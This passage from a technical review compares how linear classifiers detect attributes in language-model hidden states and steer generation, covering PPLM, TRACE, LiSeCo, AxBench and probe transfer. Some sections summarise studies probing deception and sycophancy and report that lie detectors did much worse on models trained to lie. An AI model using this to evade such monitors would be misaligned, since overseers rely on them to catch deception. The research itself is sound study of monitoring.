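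A linear score on an average is not "sufficiently expressive", however. Training on prefixes would give the classifier a reason to use the expectation stored at "but", but it would not change how the score is calculated. If the first t tokens have an average score of s̄, a new token with score s′ changes the average by

(s′ − s̄) / (t + 1)

Suppose "but" scores 4 above the average. As the fifth token, it raises the score by 0.8, which moves a probability of 0.50 to 0.69. As the hundredth token, it raises the score by only 0.04, which moves the same probability to 0.51. Yet a late "but" may change the likely ending as much as an early one. Averaging also doesn't naturally make the prediction more certain as the text nears its end. None of these papers compares the same averaged classifier trained on full texts and on prefixes, so the size of the benefit from training on prefixes is unknown.

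Another solution is to keep the classifier simple and predict endings with a separate model. In TRACE, Weng and colleagues give every word a fixed weight between 0 and 1 and multiply the weights to get the probability that a text is non-toxic. They then train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler kind of sequence model, to imitate the language model. Its structure lets them calculate the exact average of this probability over all the endings it could produce. The method can therefore make a harmless word less likely if abuse often follows it.

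TRACE reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25% to 2.6% in GPT-2 Large, and took only about 10% longer than unsteered generation. Weng and colleagues list PPLM at 52%, but this matches the result of Liu and colleagues, whose unsteered model also scored 52%, so it does not show that PPLM doubled toxicity. The drop from 25% is strong evidence that a crude classifier can control an attribute if something else predicts how the text will end. Multiplying the weights also avoids dilution, since a slur with a weight of 0.1 keeps the whole text's score at or below 0.1, however long the text is.

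### Predicting the ending from hidden states

Hidden states may already contain some of the information that TRACE gets from its second model. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes on the states at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. The probes predicted better than chance how long the response would be, which animal a story would feature and whether an answer would be correct, and they worked to some extent on other datasets. Their accuracy was high at the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

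Such a probe may be detecting properties of the prompt rather than a plan. For example, it could predict a wrong answer just because the question is hard. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares hidden states with the visible text on 599 logic questions. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a word-based classifier predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.641, and a classifier on hidden states scored 0.118 higher (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.206). Hidden states did not outperform every text-based classifier, so part of the signal was also available in the text.

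Some recent steering methods train on how the finished text turns out. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), which builds on RE-Control, trains a value function, a network that predicts the reward of the finished response from the current hidden state. As in PPLM, the method then follows the gradient to alter the model's states. But the network takes one top-layer state instead of an average, and its two hidden layers have about 34 million parameters, compared with PPLM's one thousand per attribute. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) adjusts its changes to the hidden states according to the reward of the finished text, so it doesn't have to judge prefixes.

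Because the classifier is linear, the expected score of the finished text is w times its expected average state, plus b, so a single network that predicted the average state could serve every attribute. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) develops this idea for linear scores in general. However, the next-token rule needs an expected probability, and converting the expected score to a probability does not generally give the same number. If 20% of endings score +8 and 80% score −2, the expected score is 0, which converts to a probability of 0.50, but the expected probability is 0.30.

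Predicting future states may also be difficult. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer networks to predict them for a small model on an artificial grammar. The results were inconclusive, and the paper warns that powerful probes can memorise quirks of their training data.

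## Detecting an attribute and changing it

A classifier that labeled every prefix correctly could still steer a language model poorly, because its training doesn't measure how moving the model's hidden states along w changes what the model writes. The third premise, that raising the score changes the text in the intended way, therefore needs separate evidence.

Most of this evidence comes from additive steering, which is simpler than PPLM's method. The program picks a direction v and a strength a, and at one or more layers replaces the hidden state h with

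h + a · v

The later layers then process the altered state as usual. If v is the classifier's own weight vector w, adding av raises the classifier's score by a‖w‖², whatever the effect on the model's output. Researchers therefore have to judge the steering by the output.

### Two directions from the same texts

The simplest direction to compute from labelled texts is the mean difference,

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

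where μ₁ is the average state of texts with the attribute and μ₀ the average state of texts without it. It ignores how much the states vary within each group. The covariance-adjusted discriminant takes this into account:

w = Σ⁻¹ δ

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each number in the state varies among texts with the same label and how the numbers vary together. When they vary independently, the formula divides each component of δ by the variance of the corresponding number, so noisy numbers get little weight. If the states in both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant. Given enough data, logistic regression finds the same direction under these conditions, so PPLM's classifier is probably closer to the discriminant than to the mean difference.

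Suppose that a hidden state has only two numbers. Each is on average 1 higher in positive texts, but the first has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9. The mean difference is (1, 1) and the discriminant is (1, 1/9). With normal distributions, the AUROC of a direction w is

Φ(w · δ / √(2 · variance of the score))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the discriminant, w · δ and the variance of the score are both 1.11, which gives an AUROC of 0.77. For the mean difference they are 2 and 10, which gives 0.67.

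For steering, the order may reverse. If the model responds only to movement along the mean difference, a push of length 1 along the discriminant has 78% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference, because 0.78 is the cosine of the angle between them. The rest of the push goes sideways. Adding a constant λ to both variances before dividing gives a range of compromises:

| λ | Direction | AUROC | Share of a push along the mean difference |
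|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (1, 0.11) | 0.77 | 78% |
| 5 (the average variance) | (1, 0.43) | 0.73 | 93% |
| Very large (mean difference) | (1, 1) | 0.67 | 100% |

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers had the same problem interpreting decoders. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue. The surgeon needs to know where a cognitive function originates, and the weights of an accurate decoder don't necessarily show that. The weights form a filter, which extracts a signal from the measurements, rather than a pattern, which describes how the measurements change when the signal changes.

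A filter can put a large weight on a number that does not depend on the signal. Suppose that the first number in a hidden state is the text's sentiment plus its formality, and the second is its formality alone. The filter (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves the sentiment. The pattern is (1, 0), because a more positive text has a higher first number and the same second number.

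Adding the pattern to a hidden state raises sentiment by 1 and doesn't change formality. Adding the filter lowers formality by 1. It also raises sentiment by 2, because the first number goes up even though formality contributes less to it. The model would then continue as though the text had become more positive and less formal.

Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of all the states converts it into a pattern. For the discriminant, the result is always a multiple of the mean difference. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the discriminant (1, 1/9) from the earlier example becomes (1.28, 1.28). This supports steering along the mean difference but does not prove that it works. The mean difference contains everything that differs on average between the two groups of texts, so if the positive reviews are more often about hotels, it also points towards hotels.

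### Comparing directions at equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether detection and steering work best along different directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For each model, they computed 14 directions for truthfulness and 14 for sentiment from the family in the table above, each set ending with the mean difference itself. They needed λ in any case because they had fewer texts than a hidden state has dimensions, so Σ had no inverse.

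Sadeghi and Becker compared all directions at the same small KL divergence between the unsteered and steered predictions, measured on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia, so that no direction would seem to steer better only because it disturbed the model more. They measured the steering effect for truthfulness as the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they added "Overall, the experience was" to the first 24 words of a review and measured the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones. In Llama, steering with the mean difference multiplied these odds by about 2.3.

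In all six combinations of model and attribute, detection worked best when λ was near the average variance. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, much closer to the mean difference. The last two columns below give the steering effect when λ equals the average variance, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect:

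| Attribute | Model | Best AUROC | Original texts | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

With the original texts, the truthfulness probe steered much less than the mean difference, but the best sentiment probes had 99% to 111% of the mean difference's effect across the three models. In Llama and Qwen, the most accurate sentiment probe had a λ three times the average variance. Directions between the probe and the mean difference had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

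This good result for sentiment depends largely on the texts used to compute the directions. The original probes were trained on up to 120 words of each review, but the steering was applied at the end of the shorter prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves (the "matched texts"), the sentiment probe's effect fell to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 130% for truthfulness in Gemma arose mainly because the mean difference became much weaker. Even there, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for detection was.

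The angle between the directions explains much of this. Near the probe end of the family, the cosine with the mean difference was only 0.25 to 0.46, far below the 0.78 of the two-number example. These directions disturbed neutral text less, so the limit on side effects allowed a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, but this did not make up for the lower cosine. The cosines and permitted strengths alone were enough to predict correctly where the best steering directions lay in all six cases. The prediction underestimated how well the intermediate directions steered sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the movement perpendicular to the mean difference must also have affected sentiment.

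Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model. In 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for detection. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where adding the mean difference had no useful effect.

The same runs show that a probe can detect an attribute well at a layer where steering barely changes it. For truthfulness in Llama, the best AUROC was 0.946 at layer 10 and 0.937 at layer 28. Between those layers, the effect of steering with the mean difference fell more than fortyfold, from 0.455 to 0.011, though the two effects aren't strictly comparable because each layer had its own limit on side effects. Sentiment kept responding to steering in the later layers, which is reassuring for PPLM because its classifier uses the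 top layer.

All these effects are changes in probability. Sadeghi and Becker also tested generated answers, using a third attribute, whether a model lacks a correct answer to a factual question. Adding the mean difference made the models reply "I don't know" more often, by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where their wrong answers varied across repeated attempts and by 2 to 5 points where the wrong answer stayed the same. In this test the probe did about as well as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma, but in Llama it produced an increase of 32 points, compared with 44 for the mean difference.

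Detection also transferred between models better than steering did. Sadeghi and Becker mapped the truthfulness and sentiment directions between the three models using linear maps fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance AUROC, while the mean differences kept 44% to 93% of their steering effect. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the labelled texts less well than neutral ones.

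They steered with directions computed from the last token's state, so they didn't directly test PPLM's averaged classifier. They tested averaging only for detection, where it changed the best AUROC very little. The AUROC rose by 0.006 to 0.015 for sentiment, which could be chance, and fell by 0.007 to 0.016 for truthfulness.

### The smallest push that reaches a given score

With a fixed strength, additive steering pushes a text that already has the attribute as hard as one that lacks it. A program can instead calculate how large a push it needs. To bring the score from s to a target c, the shift θ must satisfy w · θ = c − s. Any part of θ at right angles to w makes the shift longer without changing the score, so the shortest solution lies along w:

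θ = (c − s) · w / ‖w‖²

If w is (3, 4), the score is −1, and the target is 2, then the shift θ is 3 · (3, 4) / 25, or (0.36, 0.48). Adding θ to every state in the text changes a mean-pooled score by the same amount. If the program can alter only the newest of T states, the shift has to be T times as long. In a text of 100 tokens, that would probably push the state far outside the model's normal range.

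The shortest shift that reaches a given score can also miss part of what distinguishes positive texts from negative ones. In the two-number example, the discriminant's score is on average 1.11 higher for positive texts. The shortest shift that adds 1.11 to the score is (1.10, 0.12), but positive texts differ from negative ones by (1, 1) on average. The shifted state has the score of a typical positive text, but its second number has hardly changed. If later layers rely on that number, the output will change less than you would expect from the score.

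*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) turns this formula into a steering method. It trains a linear probe on the last token's state at each layer, and the user sets a permitted range for the score. For example, a toxicity probability of at most 0.005 means a score of at most −5.3. During generation, the method checks the newest state at every layer after the eighth. It leaves a state within the range unchanged and moves any other state to the nearest point on the range's boundary. This needs no gradients during generation and takes almost no extra time. PPLM's normalised sentiment updates, by contrast, continue even after the score is acceptable.

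The formula guarantees that the probe's score stays within the range at every layer where the program intervenes, and tests on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B confirmed this. The guarantee does not cover the generated text. Cheng and Amo Alonso show that it would if, for every possible hidden state, the probe's score equaled the rating of the text that the remaining layers produce from that state. They acknowledge that this strong assumption rarely holds.

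In their experiments, stricter limits led to fewer toxic or negative texts, and the perplexity stayed close to that of unsteered text. Even the most extreme limits did not remove toxicity or negativity completely, but switching the output from English to Spanish worked almost perfectly. Probe accuracy did not reliably predict the amount of control. Toxicity probes were about 90% accurate and sentiment probes about 80%, yet the method could move sentiment over a wider range. The method also worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and PPLM had the same problem with the prompt "The food is awful".

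### Five hundred narrow properties

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 properties, many of them much narrower than sentiment, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It used two sizes of Gemma-2 and gave each method up to 144 training texts per property. In the steering test, the models had to follow ordinary instructions while expressing the property. Another language model rated the property's presence, the answer's relevance and its fluency, each from 0 to 2. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

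| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of small added matrices) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

The mean difference and the linear probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference scored 2.4 times as high for steering. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each property, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain the gap. The high score for word counts shows that vocabulary alone identifies most of these properties. (The paper gives two descriptions of how it combines token scores for detection, the maximum in one place and the mean in another.)

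Both directions did far worse than a prompt. Prompting's average score rose from 0.71 with a 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 with a 9-billion-parameter one, while the mean difference stayed at 0.24. In Cheng and Amo Alonso's tests, however, their method reduced negativity more than prompting did. They prompted with one general instruction and asked models to continue the first ten words of a text, whereas Wu and colleagues had a language model write a separate prompt for each property and gave no credit to an answer that ignored its instruction.

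ReFT-r1 shows that a single direction can be good at both detection and steering. Wu and colleagues trained one vector whose dot product with each state is the detection score. During training, they also added the vector to the states, scaled by the average of the highest detection scores, and adjusted it until the model gave a high probability to texts with the property. ReFT-r1 detected as well as a probe and steered more than five times as well. An ordinary probe steers badly because it is trained only to detect.

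The weak result for sparse autoencoders may also come from how Wu and colleagues selected the directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used a supervised procedure to choose and label autoencoder directions and came close to the LoRA reference on the same benchmark. Low steering scores for one set of vectors therefore don't establish a limit on what adding a vector can do.

### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

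Bajwa and Poesio compared the mean difference with logistic regression on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They tested three attributes: deception, high-stakes conversations, and sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false claim. Unlike Sadeghi and Becker, they steered with directions from averaged states, as well as with one from attention pooling. A steering strength of 1 moved a text without the behaviour by the average gap between texts with and without it.

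The first measure of steering was the model's own yes-or-no judgement of whether a transcript showed the behaviour. On this scale, 0 means that steering did not change the judgement, and 1 means that it changed the judgement by the full difference between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it. The second measure was a rating from 1 to 10 that another language model gave to replies written under steering.

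Logistic regression detected deception and high stakes best, though its advantage over the mean difference was small. The mean difference steered both attributes best, and much better than logistic regression. For deception, the best AUROCs over two test sets were 0.722 for logistic regression and 0.696 for the mean difference. For high stakes, on test conversations unlike the training texts, the AUROCs were 0.774 and 0.737, both with averaged states. At a strength of 2, the mean difference shifted the model's judgement of these conversations by 1.34, while logistic regression shifted it by only 0.32.

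For sycophancy the order reversed. The mean difference at the last token detected it best, with an AUROC of 0.879, while logistic regression with attention pooling shifted the model's judgement most reliably. Bajwa and Poesio suspect that the data caused this. The sycophantic and honest replies share a template and differ mainly in the final answer, so averaging dilutes the useful signal, while attention pooling can concentrate on the answer. This explanation fits logistic regression better than the mean difference. If two replies to the same user message begin identically, the hidden states of the shared words are equal and cancel in the subtraction, which shortens the mean difference but should not change its direction much.

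The reversal also disappears if we look at what the model wrote. At a strength of 1, the mean difference raised the rated sycophancy of replies about arithmetic from around 1 to 9.4, while the model's own judgement moved in the opposite direction, by −0.92. No other direction had much effect on the replies' rated sycophancy. With the mean difference, the coherence rating was 4.2 at a strength of 1, compared with 9.2 at half that strength.

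The two measures also diverged for high stakes. Steering with the mean difference shifted the model's judgement of real conversations by more than the full gap, but the rating of the text it wrote rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. On prompts like those in the training data, the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54. Steering can therefore change the model's answers to questions about a text without much changing how it writes. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the rating model's scores against human ratings.

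The best layers for steering sometimes differed from the best layer for detection. Bajwa and Poesio steered both high stakes and sycophancy most effectively at layers 6 to 10, but detected high stakes best at layer 20 and sycophancy best at layer 19. For deception, the two overlapped, with steering best at layers 11 to 15 and detection best at layer 12. They chose all of these layers using the mean difference, which gave that method a slight advantage throughout.

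### Conflicting results and PPLM's classifier

Steering with the mean difference worked better than steering with a probe in most of Sadeghi and Becker's tests of truthfulness, for the 500 properties in AxBench, and for two of Bajwa and Poesio's three behaviours. These studies used different models, attributes and measures of success, so a single quirk of method is unlikely to explain the pattern. Agarwal also found that strong detection did not lead to strong steering for most of PoolBench's attributes.

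The studies disagree about how well the mean difference detects attributes. It did much worse than the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's tests but matched the linear probe in AxBench. This may be because Sadeghi and Becker used single states, whereas AxBench may have averaged states over each text, which cancels some of the variation that the discriminant has to correct for. Bajwa and Poesio's results for high stakes don't support this explanation, because the two methods scored about the same with last-token states (0.687 and 0.686) and differed only with averaged ones. Which attribute is being detected may matter more than whether the states are averaged.

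Results also conflict on whether a probe's direction can steer a model at all. It was nearly useless in AxBench, but Cheng and Amo Alonso used probes to reduce negativity. They trained their probes on 24,000 texts, and their program adjusted how far it pushed the hidden states at every token and in most layers. They did not test the mean difference with the same procedure, so the mean difference might have worked even better.

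None of this applies directly to PPLM, which steered sentiment successfully in a different way. PPLM changes the stored keys and values to make higher-scoring next tokens more likely, rather than adding w to the states it scores. A filter may be the right tool for choosing tokens. In the sentiment and formality example, a less formal word lowers both numbers equally, so the filter's score stays the same, and only a more positive word raises it. The mean difference (1, 0) would also raise the score for a word that was merely more formal. This argument assumes that the blend of possible next tokens produces states like those of real text, which is doubtful. Running PPLM once with logistic regression and once with the mean difference would test the argument, but none of these studies did so.

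## The same attribute in unfamiliar text

PPLM trains its sentiment classifier on film reviews, then uses it during generation to score texts about potatoes, lakes and paintings. The attribute is the same, but the subject is different, and the length, format or author may be too. The fifth premise, that the score tracks the attribute rather than something correlated with it in the training data, matters most in these cases.

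The steered output is also unfamiliar to the classifier, which was trained on reviews written by people. It now scores text from GPT-2, including words that steering made more likely because they raise the score. Steering can therefore produce combinations that are rare in human writing, such as the style of a rave review with no opinion.

### How two cues come apart

Suppose an averaged hidden state has two numbers. The first measures sentiment and averages +1 in positive texts and −1 in negative ones, with a variance of 1. The second measures promotional style. It has the same averages in the training reviews, because the happy reviewers also happened to write like advertisers, but its variance is only 1/4. The covariance-adjusted discriminant divides the difference between each number's averages by that number's variance, so it gives promotional style four times the weight of sentiment.

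The table shows how often three sets of weights classify a text correctly, assuming normal distributions and a threshold of zero:

| Promotional style in the texts | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes with positive sentiment, as in training | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| Unrelated to sentiment | 84% | 81% | 67% |
| Goes with negative sentiment | 84% | 50% | 9% |

Training favours the last column because it is the most accurate on the training reviews. Held-out reviews from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the two cues agree there too.

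If all the new texts are equally promotional, the accidental cue adds the same amount to every score. Many negative texts then score above the threshold, but the ranking is no worse than in the second row. A probe's accuracy can therefore fall sharply in a new domain while its AUROC holds up fairly well. Reranking uses only the ranking, so a misplaced threshold doesn't affect it.

### A useful gradient from an inaccurate classifier

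Because PPLM could steer sentiment in text about subjects unrelated to films, Dathathri and colleagues concluded that a classifier trained on another domain can still provide "meaningful gradients". Human ratings of text steered by gradients alone support this for positive sentiment.

They don't show that the classifier was accurate on these subjects. A push along the weights (1, 4) raises sentiment in every row of the table, even where the classifier is right only 9% of the time, because the weight on sentiment is positive. But 16/17 of the resulting increase in the score comes from promotional style. The text would be somewhat happier and read much more like an advertisement, much like PPLM's published samples for "The country".

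Reranking depends more directly on the classifier's judgement, and its weak results for negative sentiment suggest that the classifier often misjudged these texts.

### Cues that probes have learned

A probe meant to detect emotion may rely on emotion keywords instead. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested this with texts rich in such keywords and clinical vignettes that convey emotion without them. In all six model variants, probes trained on the vignettes transferred better to the keyword-rich texts than the other way round. A probe trained on keyword-rich texts can rely partly on the keywords, which are missing from the vignettes. Removing the keywords hardly affected the detection of whether emotion was present, but it lowered accuracy in identifying which emotion it was by 1.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

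In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) identified two accidental cues in probes for malicious requests: instruction-style phrasing and trigger words, such as "kill" in the harmless question "How to kill a Python process".

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers have studied transfer in particular detail with probes that separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural networks on single-token states from three late layers of LLaMA 30B. Probes trained on six topics were right 81% to 83% of the time on a seventh, scientific facts. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between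 53% and 60%.

Accuracy below 50%, as in the last row of the table, suggests that the classifier relies on a cue whose relation to the attribute has reversed. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) propose "close association" as a possible cue. Paris and France are closely associated, so a classifier relying on this cue would label both "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" as true. The correlation between a statement's log-probability and its truth also reverses in LLaMA-2-70B, from 0.85 for statements about cities to −0.63 for their negations.

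To find out whether truth probes measure only probability, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to tell likely from unlikely final words in text that makes no factual claim. These probes could judge statements about Spanish vocabulary, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative. Linear probes trained on truth transferred much better. With LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on the Spanish vocabulary statements. The hidden states must therefore contain information about truth beyond a statement's probability.

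Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failure on negated statements mainly to the language models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because the model Levinstein and Herrmann used has 33 billion parameters. Levinstein and Herrmann's choice of late layers may also have contributed to the failure. *Truth is Universal*, a later reply to their work, reports a classifier that is 94% accurate on simple true and false statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

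*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that truth probes also perform worse when superficial features of the presentation change, which is a much smaller change than adding a negation. This holds across model families, datasets and probing methods.

A classifier's accuracy can also depend on who wrote the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested lie detectors on models that had been told to lie and on 13 models trained to lie. Among the models told to lie, the detectors did better on more capable ones. Every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie.

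### Pooling and layers under shift

Averaging can look unimportant on familiar text and still affect transfer. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes, most of them to predict how correct a model's answer was. They kept the number of training examples at 1,800 and made the training data progressively less like the test data. Their main measure is 1 for a perfect ranking of answers by correctness and 0 for a random one. These are averages for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using a small nonlinear probe:

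| States given to the probe | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different task |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer, middle layer | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Last token of the answer, middle layer | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Random token of the answer, middle layer | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Mean over prompt and answer, middle layer | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Mean over the answer, last layer | 0.52 | −0.05 |

On familiar data, probes performed about equally well using the mean or the last token. When the probes were trained on a different task, such as summarising articles instead of answering questions, the mean was clearly better, and even a random token beat the last one. This is probably because the last token's state depends heavily on how answers end, which differs between tasks, and averaging dilutes this effect. The advantage appeared only when the training and test data differed greatly. When the training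 data included other datasets from both tasks, the mean and the last token again scored about the same.

This supports PPLM's use of averaging, but two of its other choices look worse. It reads the top layer, where transfer failed completely, and it includes the prompt in the average. Including the prompt is probably less of a problem for sentiment than for correctness. A question's hidden states cannot depend on the answer that follows, so they add mostly noise to a probe for correctness, but the opening of a review usually expresses some sentiment.

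The decline was steeper for long answers. With Llama, the score of the nonlinear middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 in the four shifted settings. Linear probes trained separately on each kind of data still worked, so the hidden states still contained the information. But the relationship between the states and correctness had changed, so a weight vector fitted to one dataset pointed in the wrong direction for another.

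For short answers, the probability the model assigned to its own answer usually outperformed any probe once the data had shifted. With Llama, this probability scored 0.57 without any training, while the middle-layer probe scored 0.26 to 0.46.

### Varied training data

If half the training reviews came from a source where the promotional texts were negative, promotional style would no longer predict sentiment overall, so the discriminant would give it no weight. Accuracy on the original reviews would fall from 99% to 84%, but it would also be 84% on all the other text in the example.

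Stacey and colleagues found that training a probe on several datasets can help more than training it on a single dataset from the same task. For short answers with Llama, probes trained on one other dataset from the same task scored 0.26, those trained on several datasets from a different task scored 0.35, and those trained on a mixture from both tasks scored 0.46. The figures for Gemma were 0.11, 0.30 and 0.35. The number of examples was the same each time, so the gain did not come from more data. In a separate test with Llama, quadrupling the examples from a different task raised the score only from 0.30 to 0.32. For long answers, variety gave no reliable benefit.

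### Opposites and matched pairs

Researchers can construct texts in which a suspected cue doesn't match the attribute, rather than rely on a varied collection to break up accidental cues. Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to the statements about cities. Average transfer improved, mostly because the probes classified negated statements about Spanish vocabulary more accurately. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to "larger than" comparisons also helped, although neither kind resembles most of the test statements.

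Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, balanced the labels instead. They appended "True" or "False" to a model's answers and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with either word, so the length and style of an answer gave no clue to the label. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The table gives the AUROC of conventional probes, followed by that of the balanced ones:

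| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval (new) | PopQA (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.77, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.74 | 0.54, 0.65 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.75, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.71 | 0.64, 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.62, 0.73 | 0.61, 0.68 | 0.59, 0.57 |

For Gemma and Llama, balancing made the probes worse on familiar questions and better on new ones, as we would expect from removing an accidental cue. Qwen does not fit this pattern, because balancing also helped on TriviaQA. One kind of probe reads the added word and the other reads the end of the answer, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

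This remedy is hard to apply to PPLM. The probes in the table are nonlinear, and with balanced labels the linear ones transferred less well in five of the six tests on new questions. Text generated during steering also has no added "True" or "False" for a classifier to use. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the balanced probes to the ends of ordinary TriviaQA answers, the probes still worked with Gemma but were near chance with Llama and showed no significant effect with Qwen.

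For sentiment, the natural equivalent is a pair of reviews that differ only in whether the writer was pleased. PPLM's technique can produce such pairs. Madaan, Bedathur and Saha (2022), in *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness*, applied it to BART, a model that reproduces its input, to give a text a chosen attribute while keeping its content. They report that adding these rewritten texts to a classifier's training data made the classifier more robust.

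The pairs are not perfectly matched, though. In one example, the aim was only to add a place name to a sentence about renting bad videos with friends, but the friends became "a group of lads in Brisbane" and much of the other wording changed too. Training on these pairs can also be circular. If the steering classifier relies on promotional style, the rewritten positive reviews will be more promotional, and a new classifier trained on them can learn the same accidental cue.

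### Regularisation

Regularisation limits how far a classifier can exploit small or unusually clean differences in its training data. In the two-number example, adding a large constant to both variances moves the weights from (1, 4) towards (1, 1), the mean difference. Accuracy falls by three percentage points on familiar reviews and rises by 14 where style is unrelated to sentiment. But regularisation does not take into account which cue is genuine, so if sentiment had been the cleaner signal, it would have moved weight towards promotional style.

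The measured benefit of regularisation depends on the amount of training data. Stacey and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1,800 examples from one task and tested it on another. It scored 0.05 when they solved for the weights exactly. A penalty on large weights raised this to 0.11, and first reducing the states to their main directions of variation raised it to 0.16. Fitting the weights gradually by gradient descent gave 0.26, about the same as the nonlinear probe. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 643,000 training examples per model, and regularising their discriminant made almost no difference. These results are consistent with regularisation mainly correcting for estimates based on too few texts. It does not remove an accidental cue that is present throughout the training data.

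Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference, which does not require estimating variances. It transferred about as well as logistic regression in the two larger LLaMA-2 models, but less well in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Changing a classifier's training data can improve detection in unfamiliar text but weaken steering there. Marks and Tegmark added their mean-difference directions to LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states to make it label false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labeled the false statements as true as confidently as it did true ones. The direction computed from "larger than" comparisons had an effect of 0.71. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to the training data made the probes more accurate on the same vocabulary but reduced the steering effect to 0.26. For the direction computed from statements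 about cities, adding negated statements raised the effect from 0.77 to 0.85. They could not explain why the two cases differed.

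## Properties the classifier was never trained on

A sentiment classifier learns only from sentiment labels, but its weight vector w also determines how the score changes when anything else about a text changes. If a change moves the averaged state by a vector u, the score changes by w · u. This is zero for every u at right angles to w. Those vectors form a subspace with one dimension fewer than the state, which is 1,023 dimensions for GPT-2's 1,024-number states. Any other u changes the score, even if it has nothing to do with sentiment, an effect called leakage.

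Suppose an averaged state has three numbers that measure sentiment, how much the text is about food, and factual accuracy. The happy reviewers in the training data often wrote about food, so training produced the weights w = (2, 1, 0) and the bias b = 0.

| Text | State | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, not about food, accurate | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| Positive, not about food, accurate | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
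| Positive, not about food, false | (1, 0, −1) | 2 |
| Neutral, about food, accurate | (0, 2, 1) | 2 |

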